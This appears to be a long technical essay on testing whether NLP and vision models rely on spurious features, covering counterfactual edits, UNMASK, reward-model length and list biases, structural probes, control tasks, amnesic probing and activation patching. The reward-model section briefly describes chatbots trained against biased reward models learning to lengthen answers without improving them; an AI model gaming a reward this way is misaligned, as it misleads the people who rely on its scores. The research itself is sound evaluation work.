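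Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether NLI models ignore the premise. Their RoBERTa model scored 91% on SNLI with both sentences and 70% with only the hypothesis. They picked examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had got right, then rewrote the premises by hand so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise in which she is in a green field, but follows from one in which the ox carries her through the Sahara. A model that ignored premises would give the same answer as before, which would now be wrong.

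RoBERTa got 76% to 90% of the edited SNLI examples right for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% for the change from neutral to entailment. These figures are rough because there were only 50 examples of each change. Even so, the second half of the paper's title is too strong, because RoBERTa used the premise most of the time but failed to use it properly when the correct label changed from neutral to entailment.

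Román Jaimes's own edited pairs support the same conclusion. A language model rewrote premises to change the label, and a tested model scored a point only if it answered both the original and the edited version correctly. A model that saw only hypotheses would score zero, because it would give the same answer to both versions. ELECTRA-Small scored 63.5%, so the premise made a difference to its answer in at least that share of pairs. Further training on such pairs raised the score to 81.0% and left accuracy on ordinary examples at 88.4%.

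A quicker check would be to delete the premise from the trained model's input. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) explain in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that the result is hard to interpret because the model was not trained on inputs with a missing premise, so its answer may reflect the unfamiliar input more than reliance on the premise. They instead swap in a premise from another, randomly chosen example. They confirmed by hand that two unrelated sentences are almost always neutral, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. Across ten datasets and four tasks, whether models changed their answers depended mainly on the dataset. GPT-3 became less sensitive to the swap with more worked examples in its prompt, even as its accuracy rose.

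The swap test detects only models that ignore the premise altogether, so a model can pass it and still use a shortcut that involves both sentences. For example, if a model predicts entailment whenever the sentences share many words, as results on HANS suggest BERT does, an unrelated premise will remove the overlap and change the prediction. Biologists and doctors have used similar tests on proteins with mutated binding sites and on skin images with the lesion removed.

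### Measuring the effect of one feature

The second design needs matched pairs, two versions of each input that differ only in the suspect feature. If f(x) is the model's output for input x, the effect of the feature is the average difference over n pairs:

effect = (1/n) × Σ [ f(xᵢ with the feature) − f(xᵢ without it) ]

Suppose a tester has four photographs of moles and digitally adds or removes surgical ink. The figures are a classifier's probabilities of melanoma, invented for illustration.

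| Mole | With ink | Without ink | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (benign) | 40% | 10% | +30 |
| B (benign) | 35% | 15% | +20 |
| C (malignant) | 90% | 85% | +5 |
| D (malignant) | 95% | 90% | +5 |

The average effect is 60/4, or 15 percentage points. Suppose the doctor inked only C and D, and the tester compares the photographs as they came from the clinic. The inked ones average 92.5% and the clean ones 12.5%. Most of this 80-point gap is due to the disease.

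Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, point out that the average also depends on which inputs one starts from. Removing the ink from C and D lowers the output by 5 points, whereas adding it to A and B raises it by 25. The second figure matters more to a patient with a harmless mole whose doctor likes to use a pen. No diagnosis in the table changes if the cut-off is 50%, so a tester who counted only changed diagnoses would find no reliance at all. And if ink raised some outputs and lowered others, the average could be zero although every output moved. (Theorists call the stricter requirement, that no output should change, counterfactual invariance.)

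### UNMASK

These experiments assume that someone already suspects a particular feature, such as the ink. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both the search for possible shortcuts in text and the edits. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the method to BERT and RoBERTa, two old models, because earlier work had established which shortcuts each one uses.

The language model GPT-4o first read batches of MultiNLI examples without their labels and proposed surface patterns, such as "the hypothesis contains a negation word". It wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any sentence pair. This gave 625 candidates, and removing duplicates and faulty code left 172.

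Ravuru and Srivastava then tested which patterns were associated with a label. They measured association with the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. A pattern needed an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and a significant result after correction for the large number of comparisons, and it had to meet both criteria again on held-out data. They kept the ten patterns with the best combination of odds ratio, coverage and precision.

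So far they had learned only about the data. To learn about the models, they looked at examples that contained a pattern but didn't have the label it usually goes with, such as a hypothesis with "not" in it that doesn't contradict its premise. A model that relies on negation should predict "contradiction" more often on these examples than on examples without negation. All ten patterns passed this screen for both models.

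In the last step, GPT-4o made small edits meant to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code checked that the pattern was gone, and a different language model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether the label still held. If either check failed, GPT-4o tried again. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a model as relying on a pattern if the edits lowered its probability for the associated label by more than 3 points on average and the drop was statistically significant.

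| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Pairs | Change (points) | Verified for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | both |
| Over 50% of words shared | entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | both |
| Shared words over 40% of all words used | entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | both |
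| "Never", "nothing" etc. in one sentence only | contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | both |
| Negation in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | both |
| "All" or "never" words of opposite meaning | contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "is" etc. in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And" or "but" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
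| "Always" or "every" in premise, "never" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | neither |

The changes are presumably BERT's, since RoBERTa's changes were under 3 points for the three patterns verified only for BERT. Both models were trained on the same data, so studying the data alone could not have revealed this difference.

In the last row, the pattern with the highest odds ratio failed for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation in the data need not lead to reliance. I agree with the principle, but this row is weak evidence for it. The 7.4-point drop is larger than two of the drops that counted as verified for BERT, and it missed significance with only 27 pairs. By the paper's own estimate, the test had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size.

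Removing word overlap could lower BERT's confidence even if BERT had never used overlap as a shortcut, because GPT-4o has to paraphrase to keep the entailment, and a paraphrase makes the inference harder. Two other results suggest that BERT did use the shortcut. In the earlier screen, it answered "entailment" too often on pairs that shared words but had another label. In a retraining experiment, using the discovered patterns to correct BERT's training raised its accuracy on HANS from about 52% to 65%.

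As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava ran the method on film reviews. Words like "stupid" and "superb" correlate strongly with the verdict, but removing them had almost no effect. None of the 13 patterns tested passed, and the average shifts were under 1 point. The researchers expected this, since sentiment words are what the task is about. BERT may still use such words, because the edit has to keep a negative review negative, so something equally negative must remain, and BERT can respond to that.

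In online comments, removing words like "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. Removing religious keywords lowered it by 43.0 points. A toxicity filter should respond to insults, so its reliance on them is hardly a fault, but its reliance on religious keywords could be the same fault as in a filter that removes posts containing "gay".

### Reward models that favour length and lists

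Chatbot developers use reward models, which are trained to score answers, usually from people's choices between two answers to the same question. A chatbot trained to get high scores will pick up whatever features raise the score. If length raises it, the chatbot's answers get longer without getting better.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models and three general language models as judges on pairs of answers created to differ mainly in one feature. The models preferred the wordier answer in 60.1% of pairs and the answer with a list in 89.5%, where indifference would give 50%. Three people also judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Averaged over five features, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time.

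Lists produced the strongest preference but the least disagreement between models and people, about 15% for the reward models, because people liked lists too. Vagueness and jargon produced over 50% disagreement. The researchers compare models with people, so they are using what Bell and Wang call the human-likeness sense of "spurious". A list may still make no difference to whether an answer is good, in which case the models and the people are making the same mistake.

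*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models for length bias using school mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong at any length. Each question had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171, and a padded version of the correct one averaging 477. A reward model that judges only correctness should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not it is padded. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct answer was short but often chose it when it was padded, so its choices depended on length.

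Several newer reward models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one, the opposite of the familiar bias toward long answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove that bias and seem to have overcorrected. Hedging also affected scores. When the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty, the five models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

### Edits that change more than one thing

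Padding an answer may also make it clumsier or introduce a mistake, and a good reward model should penalise both. Language models are prone to such side effects when they rewrite text. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typing errors, even when told to change only the target feature.

They demonstrated the problem with a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel and asked GPT-4o to make them begin with a consonant instead. In one case the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which looks like a 2-point penalty for vowels, but the rewrite had also corrected the spelling. Their remedy is to rewrite the rewrite so that it begins with a vowel again. This second rewrite also scored −5.6. Since both rewrites have clean spelling, comparing them correctly shows that the opening vowel has no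 effect.

This method assumes that the side effects of a rewrite do not depend on its direction and that they add to the reward independently of the feature under test. The first assumption is doubtful for length, since a model tends to add material when it lengthens a text and has to cut some when it shortens one. Even so, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length than simple comparisons of long and short answers had suggested. Bharadwaj and colleagues made their pairs by the same method, which may partly explain why their figure for length is a modest 60.1%.

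UNMASK compares originals with single rewrites, so the effects it measures may include such side effects. It is somewhat reassuring that GPT-4o's edits to the film reviews barely changed BERT's output. Edits that change the meaning are a bigger worry. A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits kept the correct label, but on natural language inference 45 of 50 did, counting borderline cases as failures. If one edit in ten changed the correct label and BERT's probability rightly fell by 70 points on each, the average would drop by 7 points with no shortcut involved, which is as large as the smallest verified effects. Label changes can't fully explain the effects, however, since RoBERTa was given the same edited texts and its output barely changed on some of them.

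### Edited inputs unlike anything in training

Retraining on hypotheses alone fits the model to the reduced input, but the result is a different model from the original. If the premise is instead deleted at test time, the original model receives input unlike its training data. Elazar and colleagues compromise by swapping in another real premise, though a sentence about villages paired with one about a barking dog is also unusual. Adding such mismatched pairs to the training data often made the models rely more on both sentences.

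Edited text can be unfamiliar to a model in subtler ways than missing a sentence. Fein and colleagues found that rewards correlate with how typical an answer is of particular language models' writing, weakly on average (about 0.1) but by 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. A tester who compares a person's answer with a machine's rewrite of it may therefore be measuring style. Rewriting twice also helps with this problem, because both versions are then machine-written. Testers can also examine unedited examples, as UNMASK does in its screening step. These are natural, but they have the uncontrolled differences that editing was meant to remove.

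### Features that cannot be varied alone

Some features are tied together by language or logic. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tests for gender bias by swapping pronouns, and in 34 of 240 pairs a change to singular "they" also turns "was" into "were". These pairs can be compared with the rest to see how much the verb contributes. For length, the paper fits an equation to the model's choices:

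log-odds of preferring the first answer = β₀ + β₁ × (difference in length)

Here β₀ gives the preference at equal length. On items about utilitarianism, β₁ was between 0.07 and 0.14 per token (a word or piece of a word). At 0.1, ten extra tokens would turn an even choice into a 73% preference for the longer answer. But accuracy at equal length stayed within 0.03 of the raw accuracy, so length explained little of the result. The correction requires the length difference to vary between items, so it fails for the pronoun swap, which changes length by the same amount every time.

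Cues that tend to occur together raise a similar difficulty. When several of UNMASK's patterns appear in one text, GPT-4o removes them jointly, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each. Removing only one cue can fail to reveal the model's reliance on it, as with the ink and the ruler. In the online comments, removing interjections along with the other cues lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24.3 points, but removing them alone had no statistically significant effect, so a tester may want both figures.

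In reward models, the cue is often correlated with real quality. A longer answer, for example, usually contains more information, which the reader sometimes needs. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which two methods for removing the influence of length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues ran into the same problem when they trained reward models on edited pairs that always counted against the suspect feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but for lists, where the models had already been close to human preferences, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%.

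## Probes that read internal representations

A probe is a small model trained to predict a property of an input from a network's internal representation of it. For example, a tester can train a probe to check whether a network still carries information about surgical ink several layers in. Editing the input can show that a feature changes the network's output, but not what the network computes between input and output.

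### How to train and score a probe

The tester freezes the network so its weights stay fixed, runs labelled photographs through it, and records the list of numbers h that one chosen layer produces for each. She then trains a simple classifier to predict from h alone whether the photograph contains ink, and measures its accuracy on held-out photographs. According to *Schrödinger's Tree* (Kulmizev and Nivre, 2021), researchers usually take high held-out accuracy to show that the property is decodable from h, and conclude that the network has learned it.

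The accuracy means little without a baseline. If 90% of the photographs have no ink, a probe that always answers "no ink" is right 90% of the time. Even a score far above the baseline does not show that the model has learned the property. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a 2019 blog post, John Hewitt points out that a probe can only show whether the model encodes the property in a form that this kind of probe can extract.

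### The syntactic structural probe

Much of the work on probes concerns grammar, because linguists have already labelled thousands of sentences with parse trees. The parse trees used here link each word to the word it depends on. In "Doctors mark suspicious moles", the verb "mark" is the root, "Doctors" and "moles" attach to it, and "suspicious" attaches to "moles". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "mark" and "suspicious" are two links apart even though they are adjacent in the sentence.

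Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether these distances can be found among the representations of ELMo and BERT, two language models of the time that had never been given a parse tree. Their probe is a single matrix B, which turns each word's representation h into a new list of numbers Bh. The predicted distance between words i and j is the squared length of the difference between their new lists:

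d(i, j) = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

Training adjusts B to make the total error as small as possible over all pairs of words in all the training sentences:

minimise over B: Σ over sentences (1/n²) Σ over i, j | steps(i, j) − d(i, j) |

A sentence of n words has n² pairs, so dividing by n² keeps long sentences from dominating.

Suppose a model represents each word with four numbers, and that B keeps the first three and drops the last. (The figures are invented, and in a real model B would have to mix hundreds of numbers.)

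| Word | h | Bh | Squared length of Bh | Depth in tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | (1, 0, 0, 3) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| mark | (0, 0, 0, 7) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| suspicious | (0, 1, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| moles | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

In the original representations, the squared distance from "Doctors" to "mark" is 1 + 16 = 17, while the squared distance from "Doctors" to "suspicious" is only 4. After B removes the fourth number, these distances become 1 and 3, as in the tree. The other four pairs also match the tree, so the training error is zero. Squaring helps because each link can then have its own direction, at right angles to the others, and the squared lengths add up along a path by Pythagoras's theorem.

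Hewitt and Manning recover the tree by connecting all the words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance, which in this example gives the three correct links. The distances do not show which of two linked words depends on the other. A companion probe therefore uses a second matrix, trained so that the squared length of Bh matches a word's depth, which is its number of steps from the root. In this example, the same matrix happens to fit both the distances and the depths.

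On newspaper sentences, the distance probe was scored by the percentage of links it recovered and the depth probe by how often it identified the root.

| Representation | Links recovered | Root identified |
|---|---|---|
| None: link each word to its neighbour | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| The same vectors after an untrained random layer | 59.8% | 64.4% |
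| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

The untrained layer is the most informative comparison because it mixes information from surrounding words but has learned nothing about English. The probe still recovers 59.8% of the links from it, so training added closer to 20 points than to 80. The probe also did no better when Bh had more than 64 or 128 numbers, out of the 1,024 in BERT-large.

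### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe is a trained model too, and it may owe its accuracy to its own training. If a representation merely preserves which word it stands for, a flexible enough probe can memorise that "mole" is a noun and "bring" a verb. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 part-of-speech tags, and kept that label wherever the word occurred. Nothing in English grammar predicts these labels, so a probe can only memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. Their results for ELMo's first layer were:

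| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the large one can learn nearly any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Accuracy may be slightly higher on the first layer because that layer makes individual words easier to recognise.

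*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is fairly trivial and does not resemble natural language, because the random labelling always gives a word the same tag, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case in which selectivity seemed to mislead. Its probe, which prompts the language model, scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That gap made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, though the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

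Researchers still use control tasks, but now tailor them to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when patched, meaning copied from one run of the model into another. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

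The syntactic structural probe is less open to the objection that probes memorise their training data, because a single matrix has little capacity to do so. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, trained the probe on BERT-large representations to predict distances in randomly generated trees. The correlation between predicted and actual distances was only 0.24, even on the training sentences, compared with 0.84 for real parse trees on new sentences.

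### Probes that rely on meaning or word order

A probe can also find a real signal in the representation that isn't the one it is meant to detect. For example, a syntactic probe could identify "doctors" as the subject of "mark" from the meaning of the words alone, because doctors are more likely to mark moles than the reverse. To remove this cue, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words that have the right endings. They named the results after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". A sentence such as "The blick sprams the dorfs" has an obvious parse even though the invented words have no meaning.

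The probes were trained on ordinary sentences and tested on both ordinary and nonsense sentences. One probe, trained to predict links between words rather than distances, scored an average of 15.4 points lower on nonsense sentences across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. With BERT, it still beat the best baseline by 20.4 points. The structural probe, scored by the correlation between predicted and true distances, lost more of its advantage. BERT's lead over a baseline that gives every sentence of a given length the same typical tree fell from 0.078 on ordinary sentences to 0.037 on nonsense sentences, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580 on nonsense sentences, slightly below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to its neighbour.

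Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes use meaning, but not that the models lack grammar. A probe trained on ordinary text will tend to use meaning where it helps, and they had too few invented words to train one on nonsense. Invented words are also unfamiliar to the language models, and the same difficulty arises when testers delete a premise or black out part of an image.

Word order provides another shortcut. In the four-word sentence above, linking each word to its neighbour gives two of the three correct links. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) examined how far structural probes depend on this shortcut, using Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B as well as BERT-large. They generated 80,000 sentences in which they could vary one thing at a time. Adding adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", separates the subject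 from the verb without changing how they are related. A distance of three words lowered the probe's accuracy on the subject-verb link by about 40 percentage points.

A single phrase between a subject and its verb could also mislead the probe. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", it tended to link the verb to the cat as well as the mouse. Links deep inside a complicated sentence were also harder, and at a depth of ten the trained probe did about as well as measuring distances in the model's raw representations. Word predictability made almost no difference. This seems somewhat inconsistent with the Jabberwocky result, though an unexpected word still has a meaning that a probe can use. Overall, the probes were much more accurate than either the raw representations or a guess based on word order.

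Diego-Simón and colleagues give several possible reasons for the errors. Most links in the training sentences join neighbouring words, so the probe may have learned to favour such links. The language model may encode syntax in a form that no single matrix can extract, or may itself get the syntax wrong. The accuracy score cannot distinguish between these explanations, so a tester has to check the probe for spurious features, as she would the network, with test sentences that break the correlation between being close and being linked.

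### Encoding a property without using it

Even if a probe passes all these checks and the network certainly encodes surgical ink, the network's diagnoses may not depend on the ink, because the later layers may ignore it. This is the most serious limitation of probes for detecting distorted difference-making. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) describes an experiment designed to demonstrate it.

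They trained networks on only those MultiNLI sentence pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. Tense could not help a network with this version of the task, because it never varied. They trained a second set of networks on the same number of ordinary, mixed pairs, then probed both sets for tense. They did the same for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural. The table gives the probe's accuracy for one of their networks, where guessing would score 50%. "Fixed" means that the property never varied in training.

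| Property | Pretrained word vectors, mixed | Pretrained, fixed | Random word vectors, mixed | Random, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

The probe could read a property almost equally well whether or not the property was useful for the task. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell sharply, though it stayed above chance.

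A follow-up experiment used an artificial task in which one string of letters "implies" another if both begin with the same letter, a or b. A c was inserted at random into half the strings. It was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller representations encoded less of this irrelevant information, presumably because they had less room for it.

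The networks were small and old-fashioned even for 2020, but there is little reason to think that larger ones, which have more capacity, would encode less unnecessary information. More importantly, the experiment shows only that a network encodes information its task does not require. Training without present-tense sentences does not teach a network to ignore the present tense, so its output might change if it were given such a sentence. Testing this would require varying the tense and observing the output.

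Since networks can predict patients' race from chest X-rays, a probe might well recover race from the representations of a network trained only to detect pneumonia. By itself this would not show that the diagnoses depend on race. One control is to train a second copy of the network on patients of one race and test whether a probe recovers race equally well from its representations. If it does, race probably got into the original representation as a by-product of general image features. To find out whether race affects the diagnoses, the hospital would still have to compare errors between groups of patients with similar ages and rates of disease, or alter the encoded information directly and observe the output.

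Ravichander and colleagues note that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one. If a layer's output carries no information about the border of a mole, and everything later in the network depends only on that layer, then the diagnosis cannot depend on the border. This makes probes one of the few tools that can detect when a model leaves out a relevant feature. However, a linear probe's failure does not prove that the information is absent, because a different probe might have found it.

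### When the output ignores what the network encodes

Research on spurious correlations provides the reverse case, in which a network encodes the core feature but its output relies too heavily on the spurious one. The evidence comes from deep feature reweighting (DFR), the last-layer method that did best on Waterbirds. DFR refits the last layer on data in which bird type and background are no longer correlated. In a network like ResNet-50, that layer is a linear classifier, so DFR amounts to training a linear probe for bird type.

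DFR's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was well above what Sagawa and colleagues got from ordinary training, though the two results come from separate runs. A new last layer cannot add information to the representation beneath it, so that representation must already have contained the information about the bird, and the old last layer was giving too much weight to the background. If ordinary networks misclassified waterbirds on land simply because 56 training examples were too few to learn what such birds look like, refitting one layer should not have helped so much.

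However, the network may not have learned to recognise birds from Waterbirds. Researchers usually start with a network already trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, much as Ravichander and colleagues' networks started with word vectors that already encoded tense. The method also performed poorly on NICO++, and it cannot help if the representation lacks the core feature.

If a faulty skin classifier encodes the mole's border and colour but its last layer gives more weight to the ink, retraining that layer on a modest set of balanced photographs may be enough to repair it. If the classifier never encoded the border, its developer will have to retrain much more of the network.

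### What it takes to represent a property

Philosophers have also tried to say what more than encoding is required. In 2023, Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for a pattern of activity in a language model to represent a property of its input, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) both discuss:

- Information: the activity carries information about the property.
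- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activity could, in principle, represent the property wrongly.

Probes bear most directly on whether a state carries information, in a fairly loose sense of the word. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) cites the philosopher Fred Dretske's stricter definition, under which a state carries the information that something is so only if, given suitable background conditions, the state makes it certain. A probe that is right 83% of the time does not meet that standard. Dretske's definition would also make the third condition impossible to meet, since a state that guarantees the truth cannot be mistaken.

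Probes cannot establish use, as the tense experiment shows, so Harding turns to techniques that alter the activity and measure the effect on the system's performance. A probe can provide half of the evidence for misrepresentation. When the probe links "moves" to the cat in "The mouse by the cat moves", the error may come from the probe or from the language model. The model would be a more plausible source of the error if it also continued "The mouse by the cats" with "move" instead of "moves".

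Harding includes the third condition because representing something correctly should explain a system's successes and misrepresenting it should explain its failures. *Representation in large language models* argues that neither explains anything alone, so the condition is not needed to identify a representation. Even if a definition can omit it, the possibility of misrepresentation matters when a tester diagnoses an error. A skin classifier may call a harmless mole malignant because it has encoded a smooth border as a ragged one. It may also encode the border correctly but respond to the ink, and only this second error is a mistake about what makes a difference to the disease.

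## Interventions on internal representations

A probe can show that a skin classifier encodes the presence of surgical ink, but not that the classifier's diagnoses depend on that information. To test whether they do, a researcher changes the representation at an intermediate layer, runs the remaining layers as usual and observes the output. Researchers may erase a property from the representation, replace part of the representation with the corresponding part from another input, or measure how much of an effect passes through a single component.

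### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reasoned that if BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, erasing them from its representations should make its predictions worse. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the representation h. Its weights give a direction w along which h varies with the property.
2. Remove that direction. If w has length 1, the new representation is h − (w·h)w.
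3. Train a new probe on what is left, remove its direction too, and continue until no linear probe does more than a point better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. Pass the cleaned representation to the rest of the network and measure its accuracy.

Deleting anything from a representation can harm a network, so the control was to remove the same number of random directions. The table shows results for BERT's last layer, which has 768 numbers per word. BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%, because in this version of the test it could see the word it had to predict.

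| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | BERT after random removal | BERT after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role (dependency label) | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 kinds | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 kinds | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
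| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The phrase boundaries are a clear case of encoding without use, at least in this layer, because a probe could find them but erasing them did not reduce accuracy. The 12 parts of speech did matter, since erasing them reduced accuracy far more than removing random directions did. When BERT had to predict masked words instead, this erasure lowered its accuracy on words like "the" from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In some sentences, BERT predicted "rotate" where it had predicted "and" before the erasure.

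Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical roles are important for word prediction, but their evidence for this is much weaker. Removing 738 random directions had already severely reduced the network's accuracy, and erasing the roles lowered it by only another five points. When the words to be predicted were hidden, BERT's accuracy was 4.67% after either procedure, so the comparison was uninformative.

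### Swapping part of a representation

In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source. She then runs it on the base again, but replaces part of the internal representation with the corresponding values from the source run. Unlike erasure, this inserts values that the network computed for some input.

Such swaps can test a hypothesis about how the network reaches its answer. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small causal model with named variables and pairs each variable with a part of the network. If setting a variable in the causal model and making the corresponding swap in the network always give matching outputs, the network implements the causal model, and the model is a causal abstraction of the network.

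Suppose a skin model gives a mole one point each for a ragged border, uneven colour and ink. A researcher thinks that it first combines border and colour into an appearance score V:

V = border + colour
total = V + ink

Here are two networks that both compute the right total for every mole:

Network A: h₁ = border + colour, h₂ = ink, total = h₁ + h₂
Network B: h₁ = border, h₂ = colour + ink, total = h₁ + h₂

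The base mole has a ragged border and uneven colour but no ink. The source mole has only ink.

| System | Part swapped | Value in base | Value in source | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | V | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Network A | h₁ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Network B | h₁ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Network B | h₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Network A matches the causal model here and for every other pair of moles. Network B does not, although no test of ordinary outputs could distinguish the two networks. The researcher could not find V elsewhere in B's hidden layer either, because a mole with only uneven colour and a mole with only ink produce the same hidden numbers (0 and 1), but V is 1 for one mole and 0 for the other.

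Real networks rarely encode a variable in a single neuron, so distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a rotation of the representation to find directions that behave like V when swapped. Its usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the network's output matches the causal model's prediction.

### Measuring how much passes through a component

Causal mediation analysis comes from statistics, where researchers use it to ask, for example, how much of a treatment's effect on health comes about through some intermediate factor. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied it to the way language models match verbs to subjects. For a prompt such as "The athlete", let y be the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one:

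y = P("confuse") / P("confuses")

The total effect is the relative change in y when the subject becomes "athletes". Suppose y rises from 0.02 to 50. The total effect is then 50/0.02 − 1 = 2,499. For the indirect effect of one neuron, the researcher keeps the prompt "The athlete" but sets that neuron to the value it would have had for "The athletes". If y rises only from 0.02 to 0.03, the indirect effect is 0.5. (These probabilities are invented, but GPT-2's total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000 when the verb directly followed its subject.)

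Finlayson and colleagues measured these effects for six kinds of sentence and five sizes of GPT-2. When subject and verb were adjacent, the strongest neurons' indirect effects grew steadily towards the last layers. When anything separated them, even a single adverb, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to almost nothing. Transformer-XL, another language model, showed the same two patterns, while XLNet, which trains on reordered sentences, showed only one pattern. In copies of GPT-2 with random weights the effects were close to zero, so they came from training, not the architecture.

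In English, a verb agrees with its subject in number, whether or not an adverb comes between them. GPT-2 correctly responds to the subject's number, but it appears to use different internal mechanisms depending on whether an adverb intervenes. A test of its outputs alone could miss this. However, the study changed one neuron at a time, so it could have missed information that several neurons carry together.

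### Redundant copies

Redundant information inside a network can hide what the network relies on. Suppose a representation contains two identical copies of a sentence's parse. The network uses one copy, but a probe happens to learn the other. A researcher who uses the probe to decide what to change will alter the unused copy, see no effect and wrongly conclude that the network ignores syntax.

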